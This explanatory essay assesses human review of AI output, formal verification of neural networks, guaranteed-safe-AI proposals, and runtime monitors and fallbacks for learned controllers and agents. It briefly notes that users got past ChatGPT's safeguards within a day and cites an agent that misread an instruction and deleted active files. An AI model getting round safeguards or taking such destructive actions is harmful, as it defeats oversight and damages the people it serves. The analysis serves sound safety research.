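Companies often respond to doubts about an unreliable system by promising that a person will check its work. Human review makes the system acceptable only if the reviewer sees each case in time, can recognise errors, stays attentive when errors are rare, and has the power to act on them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the 100 errors leaves 20. After months of almost entirely correct output, the same reviewer might catch only 30 per cent, which leaves 70. The rate of uncaught errors would have more than tripled even though the system hadn't changed.

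A reviewer catches an error only if all four conditions hold for it, so small weaknesses compound. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the reviewer catches only 66 per cent of errors (0.9⁴). Catching 80 per cent requires each condition to hold about 95 per cent of the time.

Reviewers can also replace right answers with wrong ones. If the system's error rate is *e*, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of the right answers, the error rate after review is

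*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

| Reviewer | Errors missed | Errors added | Total in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 80%, spoils nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 80%, spoils 0.5% of right answers | 20 | about 50 | about 70 |
| Catches 30%, spoils 0.5% of right answers | 70 | about 50 | about 120 |

The more reliable the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve it. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of its errors, the review does more good than harm only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than one in 12,500 right answers.

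### Seeing the case in time

People have time to review a result if the system must wait for their approval before acting. Review is much harder when the system can act first, as with an automatic emergency brake that leaves the driver no time to step in, or an agent that can delete a database before anyone reads its plan.

People may also not know that there is anything to review. Levy and Berger describe such a case in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026). Staff without engineering training had built an AI agent for the legal department of a large aerospace company, and it had begun to handle sensitive work. When asked, nobody could say how they would find out if the agent stopped working correctly, or who would get the alert. An agent like this can get worse when a supplier updates the model or a permission expires, even if staff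 change nothing, and it may go on producing documents that look normal.

Levy and Berger propose giving every agent a named owner, a list of everything it depends on, and regular automatic checks. Their prototype reached the expected conclusion in all six scenarios they tried, but they had written both the scenarios and the expected conclusions. The aerospace company example is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

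### Recognising the error

The broadest evidence on whether people can correct an AI system comes from experiments that compare a person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer would.

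They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks, including these two:

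| Accuracy | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 bird pictures. With the hotel reviews, they must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best when the reviewers are better at the task than the AI, and it may stop helping as the systems improve.

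The results for newer systems are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, such as chatbots. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone, so most of them can't show whether the person added anything. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the human researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

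These averages don't show whether review is worthwhile in a particular job. The experiments varied widely, and a reviewer who catches rare fatal errors could still be valuable even if they slightly lower average accuracy.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often rely too much on AI, but at other times ignore its good advice because they distrust it. The combined score can't be used to tell these two problems apart. Researchers can measure automation bias directly by giving some people a wrong suggestion and others none, then comparing how often each group makes that mistake.

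Showing reviewers more information does not reliably improve results. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor the AI's stated confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But if the AI is usually right, explanations could produce such gains by persuading people to agree with it, which would not help them notice when it is wrong.

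### Keeping attention and skill

Reviewers find it hard to keep looking for errors that almost never appear. A reviewer who checks 100 cases a day encounters about one error a day if the system fails once in 100 cases, but only about two a year if it fails once in 10,000. With so few errors, neither the reviewer nor their manager can tell whether the reviewer catches 80 per cent of them or 30.

An organisation can find out how attentive its reviewers are by secretly adding known errors to the cases they check. Of 50 planted errors, the attentive reviewer would catch about 40 and the inattentive one about 15. The planted errors would also give reviewers something to find, although they may be easier to spot than real ones.

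Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to disagree with the machine. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software adds 8.1 percentage points to the share of examinations in which the doctor finds an adenoma.

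In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how often 19 experienced doctors found adenomas without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Once the centres had AI, they switched it on or off depending on the date. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations done without AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

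The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so the fall may have had another cause. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients were slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination did not change.

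A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI for a period. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
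|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But a moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. By contrast, another small study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), compared six doctors and reported that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later examinations.

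Skill loss therefore seems possible but unproven. It would matter most when the software misses an adenoma or stops working, because the doctor then has to find adenomas unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying cognitive forcing, which makes people think a case through before they rely on the AI, for example by recording their own answer first.

### The power to act

A reviewer who spots an error must be able to stop it. Software can ensure this by holding an agent's command until a person approves it, which is safer than telling the agent to ask first. But a reviewer also needs enough time and authority to refuse. Someone who has to review 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If a manager questions every refusal and never an approval, the reviewer has a strong reason to approve.

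*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a legal requirement for human oversight can give false assurance when the reviewers can't do the checking. The paper proposes that organisations state how good their reviewers have to be. Most of the researchers who wrote it work at Scale AI, a company that sells AI evaluations.

### Sixteen agents and 750 clinical audits

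The READY method looks for the smallest amount of human review that makes an agent reliable enough. Its developers tested it with 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answered "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and stated its confidence. Answers with confidence below a set threshold would go to a human reviewer.

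The procedure had four steps:

1. Split the cases at random into two halves of 375.
2. On one half, find the threshold that needs the least review while getting at least 81 per cent of cases right. This is the target of 76 per cent plus a safety margin of 5 points.
3. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to the other half.
4. Qualify the agent only if the lower limit of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval for its reliability with review is at least 76 per cent.

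Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90 per cent of cases right, but no person reviewed any. The table compares two systems with almost equal accuracy. The counts of right answers were calculated from the published percentages.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review (first half) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review (second half) | 147 (39.2%) | 111 (29.6%) |
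| Right answers among the cases not reviewed | 178 of 228 | 221 of 264 |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lower limit | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Human review of 39 per cent of cases gave GPT-5.4 an estimated gain of about 10 points, from a starting figure of about 73 per cent. The gain is larger than the 3 points between 73 and the 76 per cent target because the target is the minimum for the lower limit of the estimate. The safety margin was also necessary. Across all the targets the researchers tried, 95 per cent of the thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46 per cent without it.

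Even 10 points is a small gain for so much review, mainly because the agents' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Its discrimination score was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 5, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If GPT-5.4's confidence had picked out only wrong answers, reviewing about 9 per cent of cases would have been enough to reach 81 per cent. GPT-5.4 actually needed 39 per cent of cases reviewed, not much less than the 48 per cent or so needed if cases were chosen at random.

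Reviewers would therefore spend most of their effort on cases GPT-5.4 had already got right. If it was as accurate on the second half as on the first, about 95 of the 147 reviewed answers were already right. Reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time would change some of these to wrong answers. Another 50 wrong answers would go unreviewed because the agent's confidence in them was high.

The amount of review needed depends heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. If they got only 80 per cent of cases right, GPT-5.4 would have to send 69 per cent of its cases for review and Claude Sonnet 5 would have to send 42 per cent. Even with reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time, every system would have to send more than 90 per cent of its cases to reach a target of 85 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the 76 per cent target only by sending all its cases.

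An agent can also fail by sending too few cases for human review. GLM-5.2 sent only 11 per cent and had an estimated reliability of 76.2 per cent, but the lower limit of that estimate, 72.5 per cent, was too low to qualify.

The study covers one kind of work, and real reviewers might do better or worse than 90 per cent on the cases that agents find hard. Its most useful result is probably that two agents with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human work.

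### Where review works well

Reviewing code before it joins a project's main version meets the four conditions unusually well. A change doesn't affect the main version until someone approves it, so reviewers have time to check it. Automated tests catch some errors, and the reviewer often knows the project well enough to find others. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests. Because errors are that common, reviewers also have a reason to stay alert. Maintainers can refuse a change, and if they approve a bad one, they can usually restore the earlier version.

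Even so, METR's study doesn't show how many faults the maintainers missed, and its results for human-written changes suggest that competent reviewers often disagree. Restoring the old code also doesn't recover data that the faulty version deleted or undo any leaks it caused.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may be better than having the person check all of it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams of humans and AI did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the results for birds and hotel reviews. For example, a clinic could let software measure a tumour if it does that more accurately than doctors, and leave the doctor to decide whether the patient is fit for surgery.

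In high-stakes work, the share of errors a reviewer can catch limits how much human review adds. Catching 80 per cent makes failures five times rarer, and catching 99 per cent makes them 100 times rarer. If a system fails once in 100 cases and only one failure in 10 million is acceptable, the reviewer can miss no more than one error in 100,000.

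## What can be proved about a neural network

Testing and human review can make failures rarer, but they can't rule them out. Formal verification sometimes can, by proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried.

Researchers most often prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. More precisely, a network is robust at an input *x* if its answer stays the same when each number in *x* changes by at most a chosen amount, ε. Even a tiny ε allows a huge number of different inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value may move up or down by as much as two steps, there are 5^3,072 possible pictures, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A single proof can cover all of these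 pictures, which are too many to test one by one.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Most verifiers use bound propagation, which works out the range of values that each part of a network can take, layer by layer. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

output = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + 0.3

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a positive output means "brake". When *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, the output is 0.3, so the car brakes. To prove robustness for ε = 0.1, we have to show that the output stays positive whenever *x*₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and *x*₂ is between −0.1 and 0.1.

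The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value at each point. Both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and since these are positive, *h*₁ and *h*₂ have the same range. The output is therefore at least 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. Because this range includes negative numbers, the method cannot prove whether the car brakes.

The output can never reach −0.1, because that would require *x*₁ to be 0.9 in one hidden unit and 1.1 in the other. If we keep the formulas instead of the ranges, *x*₁ cancels out and the output is (*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.3 = 2*x*₂ + 0.3, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The network is therefore robust, but the simple bounds, though correct, were too loose to prove it.

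Keeping the formulas is harder when a unit's input can be either positive or negative, because ReLU then follows a bent line. Suppose *x*₁ can be anywhere from −1 to 1. The simple bounds now put the output between −0.8 and 1.4. A tighter method, linear relaxation, replaces each bent line with a straight line below it and another above it. With these lines, *h*₁ is at least 0.5(*x*₁ + *x*₂), and *h*₂ is at most 0.5(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + 0.55. The output is therefore at least *x*₂ − 0.25, so it is never below −0.35. This lower bound is better than −0.8 but still not positive.

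Branch and bound removes the remaining looseness by splitting the problem into cases:

| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | Output | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2*x*₂ + 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Positive | Negative | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Negative | Positive | 0.3 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.1 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In the third row, *x*₁ must be less than −*x*₂, so *x*₁ − *x*₂ can't exceed 0.2. The output is positive in all four cases, which completes the proof.

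Two undecided units gave four cases. Twenty would give about a million, and 300 would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of this work by splitting a case only when its bounds are too loose to decide it. Even so, the National Academies note that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of successive splits in a proof. A smaller ε leaves fewer units undecided, which is one reason researchers usually prove robustness to very small changes.

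### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The 2025 competition had 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), so the totals for the two years aren't comparable.

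The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It proved 1,982 properties and disproved 1,182 by finding a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. That left about 6 per cent of the problems unsolved. Its results on five of the benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Time limit per problem | Proved | Disproved | Unsolved |
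|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

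The number of parameters is by itself a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network looks easy because some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, had removed the easiest problems from it.

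The traffic sign results are the most worrying for driving. Two of the three networks read more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly. But no program proved robustness for any of the 45 combinations of network, picture and permitted change. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for 36 of them.

The researchers who propose the benchmarks choose many problems for their difficulty, so the table doesn't show how often a proof succeeds on ordinary pictures. Ladner and colleagues give better evidence from networks trained to be robust and easy to verify. One of these networks classified 83.5 per cent of 10,000 small photographs correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0 per cent of the classifications were both correct and robust to changes of two brightness steps. It ran out of time on 6.6 per cent, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

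A wider version of that network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4 per cent, but the proven share fell to 60.3 per cent and the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often. A network trained for larger changes, of eight steps, classified only 57.2 per cent of the photographs correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. A developer who wants proofs may therefore have to accept more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

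Deployed models are much larger than those in the table. A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, has about 100,000 times as many as the table's vision transformers. The National Academies judge current verification methods to be "orders of magnitude behind" modern vision models, and consider it infeasible to scale these methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large general-purpose models.

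The competition includes one language task, but the network that the programs verify has only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network then sorts these lists, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The programs try to prove that the small network gives the right answer throughout a region containing several paraphrases of a sentence. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 regions and disproved it for the other 662. Even a proof doesn't cover the language model, which could place a new paraphrase outside the region.

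### Can the verifier be wrong?

Verifiers are software and have bugs, so a reported proof may be false. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT gave 94 such answers. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples in some problems to catch these errors.

A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This is weak evidence that all 200 properties hold. The α,β-CROWN team, which compiled the problems, had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so a program that wrongly reports proofs would rarely be caught on this set. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

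Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so a result very close to the boundary can differ between machines. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to write out its proofs, so that another program can check them and users no longer have to trust the verifier.

### From aircraft to pedestrians

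The neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, are close to ideal for verification. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and selects one of five turn advisories.

Engineers can write properties in terms of these numbers. They can require, for example, that the network never advises that no turn is needed when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. A proof can then cover every such encounter, whereas local robustness covers only small changes to one recorded case. When Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to verify ten properties in 2017, some proofs took days or never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 combinations of network and property, taking at most two minutes on each.

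Even here, a proof about the advice doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other, because the five numbers might be wrong and safety depends on a whole sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond. Another benchmark in the competition, cersyve, goes further by including a model of how the controlled system moves. The programs have to check whether a system that starts in a safe region stays there. The best programs settled all 12 problems, proving six and disproving six, but these systems have only two to six variables.

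A pedestrian detector is much harder to verify, mainly because nobody can write down exactly which inputs show a pedestrian. Each input is a grid of brightness values, and the definition would have to include people in wheelchairs, people half hidden by parked cars and children in costumes, while excluding posters and shop-window dummies. Without that definition, a developer can't state the theorem "the network detects every pedestrian", let alone prove it, and a faster computer wouldn't help. If someone did find an exact and efficient rule for recognising pedestrians, the car could use it instead of the network.

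Local robustness starts with a photograph that a person has labelled, so it doesn't require a definition of the object. The competition includes a simplified object detector, and the task is to prove that it keeps finding the same object after small changes to the picture. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. But each proof covers only small changes to one photograph, so it doesn't apply to a photograph of a different street.

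These neighbourhoods can be very small. In one benchmark, programs must prove that an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves. The best programs succeeded on 93 of 100 problems, but the camera movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

A proof can cover more varied pictures if a second network generates them. In one benchmark, an image generator makes a picture from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the scene, and another network estimates the distance from that picture. α,β-CROWN proved that the estimate was accurate enough in 8 of 21 cases and disproved this in 12. The National Academies consider this approach promising for changes such as bad weather, which simple limits on brightness often can't describe. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and someone still has to show that these include what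 a real camera would record.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

It may be easier to define safety for the whole car than for its pedestrian detector. "The car does not hit anyone" is a statement about positions and speeds, so it doesn't require defining a pedestrian in pixels. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) builds a general proposal on this idea.

They start from the premise that AI systems in safety-critical uses should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and argue that tests alone can't show that a system meets them. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on later inputs resembling the test inputs, and it may miss a fault that someone has hidden on purpose.

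The next premise is that safety depends on what a system's outputs cause, so a guarantee has to cover consequences. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore call for three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

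Their final claim, and the most doubtful, is that people can build all three well enough and at an acceptable cost, increasingly with the help of AI.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the probability that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. This is a fair answer, but ε has to be very small. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and its world model is wrong once in a million steps. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, there is a 3.5 per cent chance that the proof stops applying. To reduce that chance to one in a billion, the model could be wrong only about once in 36 trillion steps. A wrong model doesn't necessarily lead to a crash, but the proof no longer rules one out. The evidence for such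 a low ε would have to come largely from observation, which runs into the same difficulty as testing for rare failures.

People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever of them happens. The guarantee then doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour, but it can make the system very cautious. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 12 metres to stop even if it brakes hard at once, so if the set includes stepping off the pavement at any moment, the car has to slow down beside everyone it passes. Leaving this out of the set means the proof doesn't cover one of the accidents that matter most.

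They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it matters because regulators can only challenge assumptions they can see, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more accurate.

Writing the specification is a second difficulty. "Does not hit anyone" is a reasonable start for a car, but a chatbot that must never give harmful advice requires a definition of harm, and whether advice does harm can depend on almost anything about the user's life. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may stop matching what people mean by harm once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that this is hard, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of the goal, and that AI could help by proposing specifications and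 finding cases where two of them give different results. They also point to narrower tasks that are useful and easier to specify, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

A third objection is that proofs about large networks take too much computation, as the competition results suggest. This objection is easier to answer, because the verifier can check each output before anyone uses it instead of analysing the network. If a language model translates a program from one programming language to another and also supplies a proof that the two versions behave the same way, a short, trustworthy program can check the proof. The model's size and failure rate don't matter, since nobody uses a translation without a valid proof. However, a system that must act at once can't wait for a proof, so it would need a simpler, verified controller to fall back on.

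### Progress in 2025 and 2026

There is now some evidence that AI can do part of the technical work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to create a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 verification competition, solving 3,108 of the 3,373 main problems, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. But it works on the same small networks as its rivals, and people had already written the properties for it to check.

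The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the wider proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. In November 2025, ARIA dropped plans to pay a dedicated team to develop the machine learning that the approach needs. ARIA (2025) said it now expected many of these capabilities to arrive soon without its help, and probably wouldn't have found a suitable team anyway. This forecast about AI progress doesn't show that the full approach works.

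The programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and their use in cyber security, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Software is a sensible place to start because its correct behaviour is often easier to specify. An engineer can state exactly which users may read a file, or require a new program to behave like the old one, without defining "pedestrian" or "harm".

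## Monitors, fallbacks and redundancy

A neural network can control a dangerous machine without anyone proving that the network is safe, provided something simpler can take over in time. Engineers call this run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student pilot fainted during a hard turn in an F-16. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The same design works when a learned controller takes the place of the pilot.

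### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is a common form of run time assurance. It has four parts:

- A learned controller does the normal driving or flying.
- A safety controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers have verified that it works.
- A monitor checks many times a second whether the safety controller could still prevent an accident.
- A switching rule hands control to the safety controller while recovery is still possible.

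Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) towards a stationary lorry, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If it is still travelling at full speed 10 metres from the lorry, it hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, in which the safety controller can prevent any future violation. The switching rule has to hand control to the safety controller while the car is still in a recoverable state.

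If the monitor checks ten times a second, the learned controller controls the car for a tenth of a second between checks. At worst, the car might accelerate during that time, say by 3 metres per second every second. It would cover 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 25.8 metres to stop. The rule must therefore trigger braking once the gap falls below about 28 metres.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that computes all the positions a car could soon reach. The monitor switches the car to a safety controller if that region touches an obstacle or overlaps with the positions another vehicle could reach.

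The system also needs a rule for giving control back. A car that returned to the learned controller as soon as the gap was wide enough might jerk between braking and accelerating. Auto GCAS avoids this kind of repeated switching by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

The braking calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so that controller can be any size and the developer can retrain it without repeating the proof. The safety controller can be less capable than the learned one, because it only has to stop the car before it hits the lorry, not get it to its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

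### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if a safe fallback exists, the monitor detects the danger in time, and the physical model is right. The monitor and the safety controller also have to run correctly. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the more complex controller.

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car only half as fast. If the car began braking 28 metres from the lorry, it would hit the lorry at about 48 kilometres an hour. To allow for wet roads, engineers have to make the rule trigger braking at about 54 metres, which takes away much of the learned controller's freedom on dry roads as well. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system that reduces this loss by choosing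 between several verified fallbacks, prepared in advance, according to the conditions. The system kept mobile robots safe even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

An aircraft in flight can't stop as a car usually can, so the obvious fallback for a learned landing system is to climb away and try again. This works only with enough height, speed and fuel. Auto GCAS can't help during landings because the aircraft has to approach the ground, so the requirements forbid the system to act then.

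The monitor's error rate matters as much as the fallback. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 hours, the monitor misses one such choice in 100, and the fallback always works. Accidents would then happen about once in 100,000 hours. But if most dangerous choices happen in fog, where the monitor misses 30 in 100, accidents could happen about once in 3,300 hours.

A more sensitive monitor would miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms. At ten checks a second, one false alarm per million checks would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. In a study of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They aimed for the system to act only in about the last 1.5 seconds before a crash became unavoidable,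 by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

### Perception and medical advice

The lorry example assumes that the monitor has an accurate distance to the lorry. In a self-driving car, that distance may come from a learned vision system, which can make errors. The National Academies point out that even the check on whether the car is inside its operating domain may rely on learned vision, for example to recognise fog. Radar can measure the distance to a lorry without recognising it, but the car may need to recognise objects to tell a child from a post and allow for the child running into the road.

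The National Academies recommend treating uncertainty as a reason for caution. If the cameras can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down, which gives the vision system a better view and keeps the car in a recoverable state. The car should also give a very wide margin to any unfamiliar object that looks capable of moving. This seems sensible, but it doesn't help when the vision system wrongly reports an empty road with high confidence.

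All three premises are weak for medical advice. To flag "lie down in a dark room" as dangerous, a monitor has to identify a possible brain bleed, which means doing much of the diagnosis itself. "See a doctor" is a reasonable fallback for a rash, but not for someone who needs an ambulance now. No equation predicts what a patient will do with the advice, or how the illness will develop, as precisely as the laws of motion predict a braking distance.

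Narrower checks can still help. A short program can check a suggested dose against the maximum in a reference table and a suggested drug against the patient's recorded allergies. It would catch a tenfold overdose but miss the wrong drug at a normal dose.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An AI agent's actions often have no equivalent of a car's braking distance, because a single action, such as deleting a file, can do the harm at once. The monitor therefore has to check each action before it takes effect, which is difficult because a mistaken action can look normal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that misinterprets an instruction and deletes active files that match the word "old". The harm from a misdirected email is also hard to predict, because it depends on who reads it. Stopping the agent is usually a safe fallback, but if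 it stops halfway through moving a customer database, the database may be unusable.

Engineers can make more of the agent's mistakes recoverable. One way is to give the agent access only to the tools, files and accounts its task requires, a practice called least privilege. If an agent can issue at most 50 refunds a day of up to $100 each, wrong refunds can't cost more than $5,000 a day.

Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. A "delete" command can move files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, and an outgoing email can wait as a draft. If an agent wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 jobs, and staff notice 95 per cent of these mistakes within the 30 days, it permanently loses a file once in 20,000 jobs.

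Some actions, such as sending a message to a customer, can't be undone. For these, the software can require a person to confirm the exact action first, although this has the weaknesses of any human review. If people confirm only irreversible actions, they get fewer requests and can look at each one properly.

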